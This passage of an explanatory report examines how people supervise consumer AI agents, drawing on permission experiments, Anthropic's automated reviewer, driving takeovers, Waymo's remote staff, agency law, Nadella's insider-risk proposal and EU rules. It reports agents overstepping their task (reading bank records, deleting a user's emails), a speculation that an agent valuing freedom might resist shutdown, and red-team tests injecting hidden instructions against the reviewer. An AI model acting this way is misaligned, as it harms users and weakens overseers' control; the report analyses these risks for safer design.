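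Outsiders ran two other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the same models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the reviewer added.

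### Email and shopping

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment with consumer tasks. Yan asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the job. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

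| How permissions worked | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user set four standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People blocked far more here than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that seven of the 18 requests deserved a refusal, whereas the testers saw one bad command among many good ones. The requests also described each action in ordinary language, and the session was too short for anyone to get very tired.

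The AI model in the second group identified all seven unrequested actions and asked the user about each one. Every failure in that group came after the user approved the action. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the job required. Automated review works much better when it can block actions than when it only asks the user about them, but users must then accept an agent that sometimes won't do what they told it to.

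Standing rules did worst because people mostly used them to postpone the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan warns that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but leaves the decision unmade.

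Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. More than four fifths of people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Approving the call counted as a failure in the experiment because the task didn't require it. Outside an experiment, a user who approves $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance.

An automated reviewer for shopping could catch some mistakes as easily as it does in programming. If the parent writes "twelve lemons" and the agent orders twelve kilos, the reviewer can compare the two, and it would still do so on the hundredth order, long after the parent had stopped checking. But while any programmer can recognize a dangerous command, a dinner reservation looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the customer is busy. Benning's agent had that information. If the shopping reviewer worked like the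 one in Claude Code, it would ignore everything the agent reads, including the customer's calendar. This would protect it from hidden instructions, but it would also miss the conflict.

Mistakes in email are also harder to undo. Claude Code can edit a project freely because the old version is still there. A deleted email can be recovered only while it stays in the trash, and a sent email can't be recalled. A developer who brings automated review to email should therefore let the agent sort and label messages without a check and treat sending as one of the riskier actions.

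Anthropic is more cautious in the browser than its programming results might suggest. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* tells users of auto mode to watch closely, or approve each action themselves, when money, messages in their name or important files are involved. In every mode, Claude must ask before entering sensitive information into a website, and it may not buy anything, create accounts or permanently delete email. The user has to complete every purchase, as with Google's shopping cart. This prevents accidental purchases but means that Claude can't finish a parent's weekly shop.

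Even programmers are wary of giving agents this kind of access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant permission if the agent could only read, but 58.9% would never give it access to their email or other personal information, and an email assistant can't start work without access to email.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how Claude Code's users changed with experience, shortly before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops, typically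 about 45 seconds.

Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit others. Experienced users may give Claude harder jobs, which need more correction. The study covered only people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and was not a typical user. Users also don't always interrupt to prevent a failure. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps proceed without intervening.

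The approach also depends on someone being present to supervise. A programmer can watch a 45-second turn and run the finished code to see whether it works, but a parent whose agent shops overnight cannot watch it work or test the result in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex jobs it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working" without asking for clarification, so it discourages some of these useful questions along with the tedious ones. That suits a programmer who has written detailed instructions, but it would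 have made a wrong answer more likely in the aquarium task, where the agent needed to know whether the family lived in Washington.

### Is the person or the design at fault?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw a different lesson from approval fatigue. They accept that people tire, trust machines too readily and lose skills they don't practise. But they argue that makers design agents that worsen these problems, by overwhelming users with details and repeatedly asking for approval, and then rely on those same users to prevent harm. They want the supervisor's needs to count as much as the agent's abilities.

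They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its model on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired users would then approve even more, and the next model would learn from those approvals. This is a prediction, but the Magentic-UI display that made people more confident in wrong answers shows that neat presentation can create misplaced confidence without such training.

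Anthropic's experiment can't settle the disagreement because it compared an automated reviewer with people answering one particular kind of request, and that kind of request may explain their poor results. Yan's participants did much better with plain descriptions, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to credit the wording. Yan's second group had only 10 requests instead of 18 and still blocked no more than the first, so asking less often doesn't seem to be enough to get careful answers, though it may be necessary.

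Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit a household agent. One is to let the agent finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it, so that the parent reviews one basket instead of forty separate items. Another is to have people write down their own view before they see the agent's. A parent who has first typed "about $120, no nuts" is more likely to notice a $190 basket with almond biscuits. They also propose automated checks, but as a supplement to human judgement. In auto mode, the software takes over part of that judgement by deciding what the user meant to authorise.

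They also suggest planting known errors to check whether the supervisor is still paying attention, which is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. For example, a shopping agent could add twelve kilos of lemons to the basket once a month. If the parent approved the order, the app would remove the lemons before placing it and point out the mistake. Someone who normally catches half of all errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about 3% of the time, while someone as inattentive as the average tester would do so about 48% of the time. After five misses, the app could reasonably stop relying on that person's approval and set a lower spending limit. Planted errors would also give the parent something to find when the agent seldom makes real ones.

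Users might hate having lemons planted in their baskets, and a company that did this could lose customers to one that didn't. Mitchell and colleagues admit that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. Other remedies, such as enforced breaks, rotating supervisors and training, assume that the person supervising has an employer. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that even professionals look for oversight that is efficient rather than perfect. A parent has even less reason to spend an evening supervising an agent that orders groceries, so the agent's maker has to decide which two or three questions are worth asking the user and let software check the rest.

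## Comparisons with drivers, remote staff, children and employees

Some ideas for supervising consumer agents, such as enforced breaks and rotating supervisors, come from the workplace. Others come from cars that steer themselves, the remote staff who assist robotaxis, and the care of small children. Only some of the reasons supervision works in each of these settings also apply to a parent using a shopping agent.

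### Drivers who watch and drivers on call

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road for trouble and be ready to intervene at once. At Level 3 the car monitors the road, and the driver may read or watch a film until a takeover request sounds. The car must therefore detect that it is reaching its limits while the driver still has time to respond.

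OpenAI's Watch Mode made the user like a Level 2 driver, who must supervise constantly. A dot that works overnight and sends its owner a question is closer to Level 3, where the driver can stop watching but must take over when asked. A parent needs to know which kind of agent they have. If an agent asks for only 91% of the approvals it should, the user still has to look out for the rest, so a maker who tells them to relax is in effect selling a Level 2 system as Level 3.

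*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request or hazard and the driver's first response, such as braking. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and situations ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

| Circumstance | Effect on average takeover time |
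|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A phone or other device in the driver's hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request with sound instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and sound come from five or fewer studies each.

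Drivers who had more time used it, for example to check their mirrors, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily bad. Zhang and colleagues advise engineers to give drivers enough time instead of trying to get them to take over faster. They cite two reviews. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate.

A consumer agent can often give its user far more than ten seconds to respond. A shopping agent can wait at the payment page until the evening, so it avoids the hardest part of Level 3 driving, which is getting a distracted person to take back control of a moving car. This is a good argument for using the driving levels as a model for agents.

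The averages make takeovers look safer than they are because they leave out drivers who never responded, and because crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the typical one. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, reports that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

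Many Level 2 cars check the driver's attention with sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver. These can detect idle hands or averted eyes, but not whether the driver understands the traffic. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reviews research finding that this understanding also affects how well a driver takes over. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent, which would remove one distraction without the car having to detect it.

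Watch Mode checked only whether the user was active. A laptop camera could also track the user's eyes, but the people who tested Magentic-UI missed errors even while looking at the screen.

The larger difference is what the person sees when they look up. A driver who sees a stopped lorry can usually brake or steer around it, and knows within seconds whether that has worked. Suppose an agent fills in a school-trip form on Monday and gives last year's emergency phone number. The parent could correct the number in ten seconds at any time that week, but the form looks complete, so they have no reason to check it. On Friday the child is ill, and the school rings a number that nobody answers.

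Takeover research measures the time between an alarm and a response. When an error is hidden, nearly all the delay comes before any alarm, so a louder notification or a quicker user would barely help. A short summary on Monday listing the details the agent had copied from old records would help the parent more.

Practice may still help. Drivers were one second faster at taking over when they had done it once before, and Zhang and colleagues would put more effort into preparing drivers than into inventing new alerts. A parent who tests the stop command could also practise undoing one of the agent's actions.

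### Remote staff who answer requests

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when its software is uncertain, the car contacts an employee in an office. Waymo, which had 3,000 cars in February 2026, describes its system in *Advice, not control* (2026). The car sends a specific question, a staff member answers, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. Nobody watches the car continuously, and Waymo's staff don't steer it, unlike the operators who control NEO's arms. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

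These staff have advantages that a parent at work lacks. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told Markey that its remote assistants complete a training course, work where the company restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation, and must leave their desks during breaks. Their shifts last 12 hours, but they have time off for fatigue. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, another of the seven companies, remote assistants fill in a questionnaire before every shift about whether they are well rested and sober.

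Asking remote staff a narrow question may matter as much as training them. An employee asked whether a lane is closed can look at the camera image and answer, but would have to check much more to approve the whole journey.

Human answers can still be wrong. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, in a case that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together. The same test suits a consumer agent and its user, because their combined safety depends on both how often the agent makes errors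 and how many of those errors the user catches.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 cars. Its cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, which is about 40 a minute. If every ride needed one minute of help, about 40 of the 70 assistants would be busy on average. The real figure may be much lower, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help, so outsiders can't calculate the spare capacity.

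### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them, and that Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stalls. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests spiked. The staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars stalled.

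Waymo had set up these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That afternoon, the cars all followed the same cautious rule in response to the same event, rather than developing separate faults.

A calculation shows why ordinary staffing can't cope with this. Suppose a company has 600 cars on the road, each car needs help once an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, 10 assistants are busy, and if the requests are independent, 20 are enough for all but about two minutes a day.

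Suppose a power cut affects 200 of the cars. Each one reaches a dark signal after every 3 minutes of driving and requests help. Twenty assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 10 minutes to help all 200 cars once. Each car therefore drives for 3 minutes and stands still for 7, even if the other 400 cars make no requests.

| Assistants on duty | How often the cars ask | Standstill per request |
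|---|---|---|
| 20 | At every dark signal | 7 minutes |
| 40 | At every dark signal | 2 minutes |
| 50 | At every dark signal | About 1 minute |
| 20 | At one dark signal in ten | About 1 minute |

Waymo could keep five times as many remote staff as it needs on an average day, or it could have its cars request confirmation less often. It chose the second option, and now sends its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This costs much less, but it is safe only if most of the confirmations were unnecessary.

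The table is also optimistic because it treats the cars as independent. A comment on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may release a car that can't move until another one does.

Household agents have more supervisors per machine. If a supermarket redesigns its checkout page and 10,000 shopping agents stall on the same morning, each of the 10,000 owners gets one question. Requests don't queue unless the agents depend on shared staff, such as NEO's operators or the supermarket's customer service. But one event can stop several machines in the same home. If the broadband fails, the vacuum, the bed and the shopping program may all need help from one parent who isn't on duty.

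Makers of AI agents can copy the practice of asking narrow questions and stopping safely when nobody replies. They should also test what happens when something all their agents rely on fails, and count how many requests each person receives.

### Small children and the ability to predict them

People sometimes compare supervising an AI agent to looking after a small child, who can do a lot but doesn't recognise danger. Research on preventing childhood injuries describes supervision more exactly than most writing about agents does. *Stages of development and injury patterns in the early years* says supervision is best when the caregiver is "within both sight and reach" of the child. The three dimensions of supervision are attention, proximity and continuity.

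A parent watching a child from a playground bench has attention without proximity, and the reverse is true of a parent who sits beside the child reading a phone. Continuity means maintaining both without a break. For a software agent, proximity means having a stop control that works wherever the user is. Summer Yue had attention but not proximity until she reached her Mac mini.

Closer supervision seems to protect children. *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* reviews a study of children aged 2 to 6½ in an emergency department. Children who came in with an illness normally received more supervision than those who came in with an injury. This doesn't prove that supervision prevented injuries, since families that supervise more closely may also differ in other ways.

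A caregiver can be present without paying close attention. *Injury incidence, determinants, and associated burden among children aged 0–17 years*, a survey of children in the Chinese province of Henan, found that a caregiver was present at 54% of injuries but was supervising closely in only 29% of those cases, or about 16% of all injuries. Even close supervision therefore sometimes fails to prevent injury. Estimating how much it protects children would also require knowing how often caregivers supervise closely when no injury occurs.

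*The role of supervisory neglect in childhood injury*, from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, adds that nobody can supervise a child all the time. Parents also put gates across stairs and lock up medicines. *Stages of development and injury patterns in the early years* says that separating a child from a hazard is, in principle, the most effective way to prevent injury. For an agent, the equivalent of a locked cabinet is a login that can read email but not delete it. This approach applies almost unchanged to agents, and may be easier to enforce with software, since an agent without the password can't get around the restriction the way a toddler might climb a fence.

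Parents relax their supervision as a child grows. The Saskatchewan Prevention Institute, a Canadian organisation, explains that caregivers who understand a child's abilities know when it is safe to give more freedom, and that a three-year-old needs very different supervision from an eight-year-old. A parent has usually watched the child for years and knows, for example, whether the child tends to climb things or run towards water. Children also learn from correction, so a parent who has taught a child not to touch the oven can expect the child to remember.

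An agent can keep a correction too, if the software stores it and the model follows it. But the maker can replace the model overnight, and the agent may then behave differently while keeping its name, voice and list of preferred brands. The newer version can be worse, as with the two Roborock vacuums.

Suppose a parent's shopping agent gets 100 weekly orders right over nearly two years. An agent that got 3% of orders wrong would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so the parent has good reason to think the agent's error rate is lower. But if the maker changes the model every three months, the parent sees only 13 orders from each version. An agent that got one order in five wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right.

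An agent's record from before an update still has some value, because the new version probably resembles the old one, but the user can't see how closely. Children's abilities also develop in a roughly familiar order, so a parent who has seen one child learn to climb knows what to expect from the next. An agent may write good software and still get a grocery order wrong, so a user can infer little about how it will do at an easier task from its success at a harder one.

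Makers have some advantages over parents. They can test an update on thousands of simulated orders before releasing it, and restore the old version if the new one does worse. They can also apply one family's correction to every agent, whereas each child has to learn about the oven separately. When an update changes what the agent does, the maker should tell owners and again ask them to approve the first few orders, because permission to spend $150 shouldn't pass automatically to a model that the parent has never seen shop.

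### Employees and the limits of incentives

An employer who delegates work faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The agent, here a person such as an employee or broker, usually knows more about the work than the principal who delegated it and may want something different. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses this theory and the law of agency to examine AI agents.

Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website with a $100,000 investment. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back or whether it may hire help. An employee would face the same gaps, and legal rules for filling them have developed over centuries. For example, a human agent normally needs the principal's consent to delegate part of the job, except in an emergency when the principal can't be reached and the agent must protect the principal's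 interests.

That rule would be useful at home. Suppose a sensor reports water on the kitchen floor while the owner is on a flight. An agent that followed the rule could call a plumber to stop the leak but would leave the choice of a new dishwasher until the owner landed.

Employers also have ways to influence people that don't work on software. Consider a housekeeper who does the shopping and could keep $20 of the change. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the chance of discovery and *L* what the housekeeper would lose in pay, reputation and future work. Cheating is a bad bargain when

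*q* × *L* > *G*

If the chance of discovery is only 5% and the job is worth $3,000 to the housekeeper, the expected loss is $150, well above the $20 gain, so the employer seldom has to check the receipts.

A shopping agent has no wages to lose or rent to pay, so the threat of dismissal doesn't motivate it to be careful as it would an employee. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train an agent to value its own money, but Kolt points out that this could create the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to control. An agent trained to value its freedom might resist being switched off.

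Incentives also often address the wrong problem. Kolt distinguishes motivation from competence. A disloyal employee can do the job properly but chooses not to, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't handle an unfamiliar situation. A bonus wouldn't have helped Muse learn that Matt Robb didn't know a buyer was at his door.

Motives still matter because the company that makes the agent has them. Kolt asks whose interests an agent should serve when the company that runs it has its own commercial aims. A shopping agent that prefers the retailer's more expensive cheese may be doing what the retailer trained it to do. Cancelling the subscription costs the company money, even though it won't shame the agent, and legal liability can also cost the company money.

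Dismissing an agent gives a household only limited protection. Withdrawing its logins stops it from doing more damage there, but if the owner signs up again, the replacement may be the same model with the same fault. Other copies also keep working for other families.

Checking an employee's work deters carelessness as well as detecting it. If an employer inspects one receipt in ten, the housekeeper has to be careful with all of them. An agent doesn't become more careful because someone checks its work, so a parent who reviews one order in ten finds only about one in ten isolated mistakes, even if they catch every mistake in the orders they review. Reviewing one order in ten works much better for mistakes that recur. If the agent adds a paid delivery option to every order, the chance that the parent has reviewed at least one of them reaches 90% after 22 orders.

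Kolt doubts that human monitoring can keep up with agents that work faster than people, and warns that AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Anthropic's later test of its automated reviewer is more encouraging. Kolt also notes that developers can make AI agents record everything they do, which is an advantage over employees.

Other scholars accept many of these limits but still defend using agency law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying it directly and proposes treating it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) criticises Kolt for not showing how developers could put the ideals into practice, and suggests drawing on agency law when training models. A model trained this way might ask before accepting an offer because a careful human agent would, even without the threat of dismissal.

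*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that this debate relies heavily on the common law and neglects other legal systems. That is a bigger problem for anyone who wants one legal standard for agents sold worldwide than for a designer who only wants a sensible rule for when an agent should ask the user.

### Nadella's proposal to treat models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a version of the employee comparison that doesn't depend on motives. On 10 October 2026, he wrote that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks, the term security departments use for people whose authorised access lets them do harm. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his reason, that any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised".

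*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports Nadella's point that companies already manage powerful insiders by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and setting boundaries. None of these measures depends on the insider caring about pay or reputation. For example, a tired or careless bank clerk can't empty the vault by mistake if opening it requires a second person.

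*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) goes further, arguing that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended) inside a government agency can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that posed by staff. The comparison may hold for the damage, since a leaked file is equally public whoever leaked it, but it holds less well for prevention, because an agency can't question a model about its debts or appeal to its loyalty.

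NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists Nadella's seven principles. They are meant for companies, but several would suit a household.

| Nadella's principle | What it could mean for a shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Independent controls | The agent can't raise its own spending limit |
| Observation | The app keeps a readable record that the agent can't alter |
| Containment | The parent can stop the agent in the middle of an order |
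| Model diversity | A different model checks unusually large orders |
| Verifiability | The maker keeps testing the whole product, including with failures and attacks |
| Independent auditability | Someone can check the orders without relying on the agent's account |
| Incident disclosure | The maker tells families promptly when the agent has gone wrong |

A company can assign these jobs to its security staff, but a parent has to rely on the maker for most of them. That reliance is hard to reconcile with Nadella's statement that users of AI can't hand over their responsibility to a model's supplier. Mijares Torres (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, notes that Microsoft makes a consumer product, Copilot, and also supplies companies with AI models and infrastructure. Microsoft would therefore have to provide much of this protection for its own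 customers at home.

It is especially hard for households to have an agent checked by another company's model. Meta makes both Muse and the program that checks it, and Anthropic makes both Claude and its reviewer. A separate reviewer can still catch many errors, but a family has no simple way to find out whether the agent and the reviewer miss the same problems. Nadella warns that AI systems monitoring one another without independent safeguards could become "nested black boxes".

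A family has some records of the agent's activity that are outside its maker's control. The bank lists what the agent spent, and the shop confirms what the agent ordered and where the goods are going. A parent who compares these with the agent's own record once a month can find a duplicate payment or a subscription that nobody wanted.

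## What the law requires of makers and users

The law can require makers to provide some protections that families can't arrange for themselves. But as of December 2026, few binding rules cover how a private person supervises an agent, and some of the most relevant rules don't apply yet.

Suppose a man asks an agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for the nights of 12 and 13 June, with free cancellation. The agent books a non-refundable room for 12 and 13 July and pays $400. He notices a week later, and the hotel won't give the money back.

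### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect faults as it runs, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, and have a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state.

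A booking agent that met these requirements would have shown the man the month and the refund terms clearly enough for him to refuse the room. It would also have had a working way to stop it, which Summer Yue did not have when she typed phrases to OpenClaw. Reversing a booking is harder because, even if the maker adds an undo button, only the hotel can return the money.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so it doesn't require approval of every click. It also doesn't set a minimum share of dangerous actions that people must catch. Anthropic's testers could have refused every dangerous command, but they approved 86% of them. A maker could perhaps satisfy much of Article 14 with controls that people seldom use well, although a regulator could object that the article requires oversight to be effective. The article is more specific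 about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### Why most consumer agents fall outside Article 14

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The Act's Annex III lists the uses in eight areas, which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Annex III High-Risk AI Categories Sector Guide* names as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, not on how advanced its technology is. A simple program that screens job applicants can be high-risk, while an agent that reads a family's email, spends its money and books its holidays usually isn't.

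Private users also have no oversight duties. The Act gives those duties to the "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes from that term anyone who uses a system in "a personal non-professional activity". A self-employed photographer who has an agent book a room for a wedding shoot could be a deployer, but is not one when using the agent to book a family holiday.

This definition exempts families from rules written for employers, but Article 14 would still cover the design of a high-risk system sold to households. The article lets makers build in safeguards or tell the deployer which ones to put in place. A home has no deployer, so the maker would presumably have to build in all the necessary safeguards.

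Makers don't have to teach their customers much either. The Act's general duty on AI literacy, in the amended version reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a company's staff and others who operate its systems on its behalf, so it doesn't extend to the man in Lisbon.

Even the makers of high-risk systems don't have to follow Article 14 yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. A system already on the market by its date generally has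 to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). A maker that replaces its model every few months may therefore soon lose the exemption.

One part of the Act does apply to consumer agents now. Since 2 August 2026, makers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. The duty should cover an agent that haggles with strangers in an EU country, the way Muse did for Matt Robb in Toronto. It might also mean that a hotel clerk learns the caller is a program, but it wouldn't recover the $400.

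### Robots under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) describes supervision of autonomous machines in more detail than the AI Act does. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires a "supervisory function" for mobile machines that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement.

The supervisory function lets a supervisor receive information from the machine remotely. The machine must warn the supervisor of present or imminent dangers that need intervention. The supervisor may start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not run while the supervisory function is switched off.

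These rules fit a driverless tractor better than a stuck robot vacuum, because they address the danger of someone restarting a heavy machine without seeing who is standing beside it. An owner who is away when the machine stalls shouldn't be able to restart it without first looking at a camera image.

The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with WiFi is radio equipment, so the Regulation does not require it to have a supervisory function, but it must still meet the radio directive's safety requirements. The Commission's guide to the older machinery directive distinguishes gardening machines from housekeeping appliances. Under that distinction, a robotic mower stays within the machinery rules. Any rules to protect hedgehogs from these mowers at night are left to towns.

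The Regulation doesn't mention humanoids, so it is much less clear whether the exclusion covers them. 1X could call NEO a household appliance because it does housework, is meant for homes and contains a radio. A regulator could answer that a 66-pound robot that walks among children and opens the front door is very different from an appliance such as a dishwasher. If NEO counted as machinery, 1X would have to supply a supervisory function for autonomous work. An Expert Mode session would go well beyond that function, since the operator uses the robot to fold shirts instead of just stopping or parking it. 1X would also have to show that full remote control was safe.

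Classing NEO as machinery wouldn't make Article 14 apply to it directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of the Act's articles apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte explains that the Commission must instead write the requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law, in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also limits when software turns a household product into a high-risk one. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, software used only for convenience or automation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vacuum's program for choosing which room to clean first is for convenience, while a program that stops a humanoid robot from stepping on a toddler is for safety. Needing outside testing only for radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk either.

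Makers can also follow ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers servant robots that fetch and carry, robots that support a person's body and robots that carry people. It requires makers to design robots so that a wrong autonomous decision doesn't create an unacceptable risk of harm. For NEO, this could mean limiting how hard its arms can push, so that it doesn't injure a child it mistakes for an object. The standard excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. ISO has worked on a revision that extends it to service robots more widely, so buyers should check which edition a robot was certified under.

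The standard is voluntary. It covers physical hazards, so a robot could comply fully and still put the grandfather's mug in the dishwasher. Neither the standard nor the Machinery Regulation helps the man with the July hotel room, because his agent is software with no physical form.

### Compensation in Europe

The man's best hope would be to cancel the booking. EU and UK law normally give people 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates. The hotel can keep his money unless its terms or website were at fault.

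The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and the software in a robot. A maker is liable for the damage that a defect causes, even if the maker was not careless. The defect can come from an update, or from the lack of a security update that the maker should have supplied. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult for the claimant, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A court can also order the maker to disclose evidence, which matters when the only full log is on the maker's servers.

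The Directive doesn't help the man in the hotel case, because he has lost only money and it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If NEO scalded a guest, the guest could claim. So could a family whose agent permanently deleted its photographs, but probably not if the family could restore them for free. Yue would therefore have had a weak claim for the trashed emails, even in Europe. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, which may protect the developers of an agent like OpenClaw.

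Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, comes closer. It requires a digital service to match its contract and to work as a consumer can reasonably expect, even if the consumer pays with personal data instead of money. An agent that confuses June with July arguably fails this test. The man could require the maker to fix the fault, get a price reduction if he paid money for the agent, or end his contract if the fault is serious enough. Whether he could also recover the $400 depends on national law.

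### Payment disputes in the United States

American law protects people well against thieves who use their accounts, but much less against bad purchases made by someone they trusted with the account.

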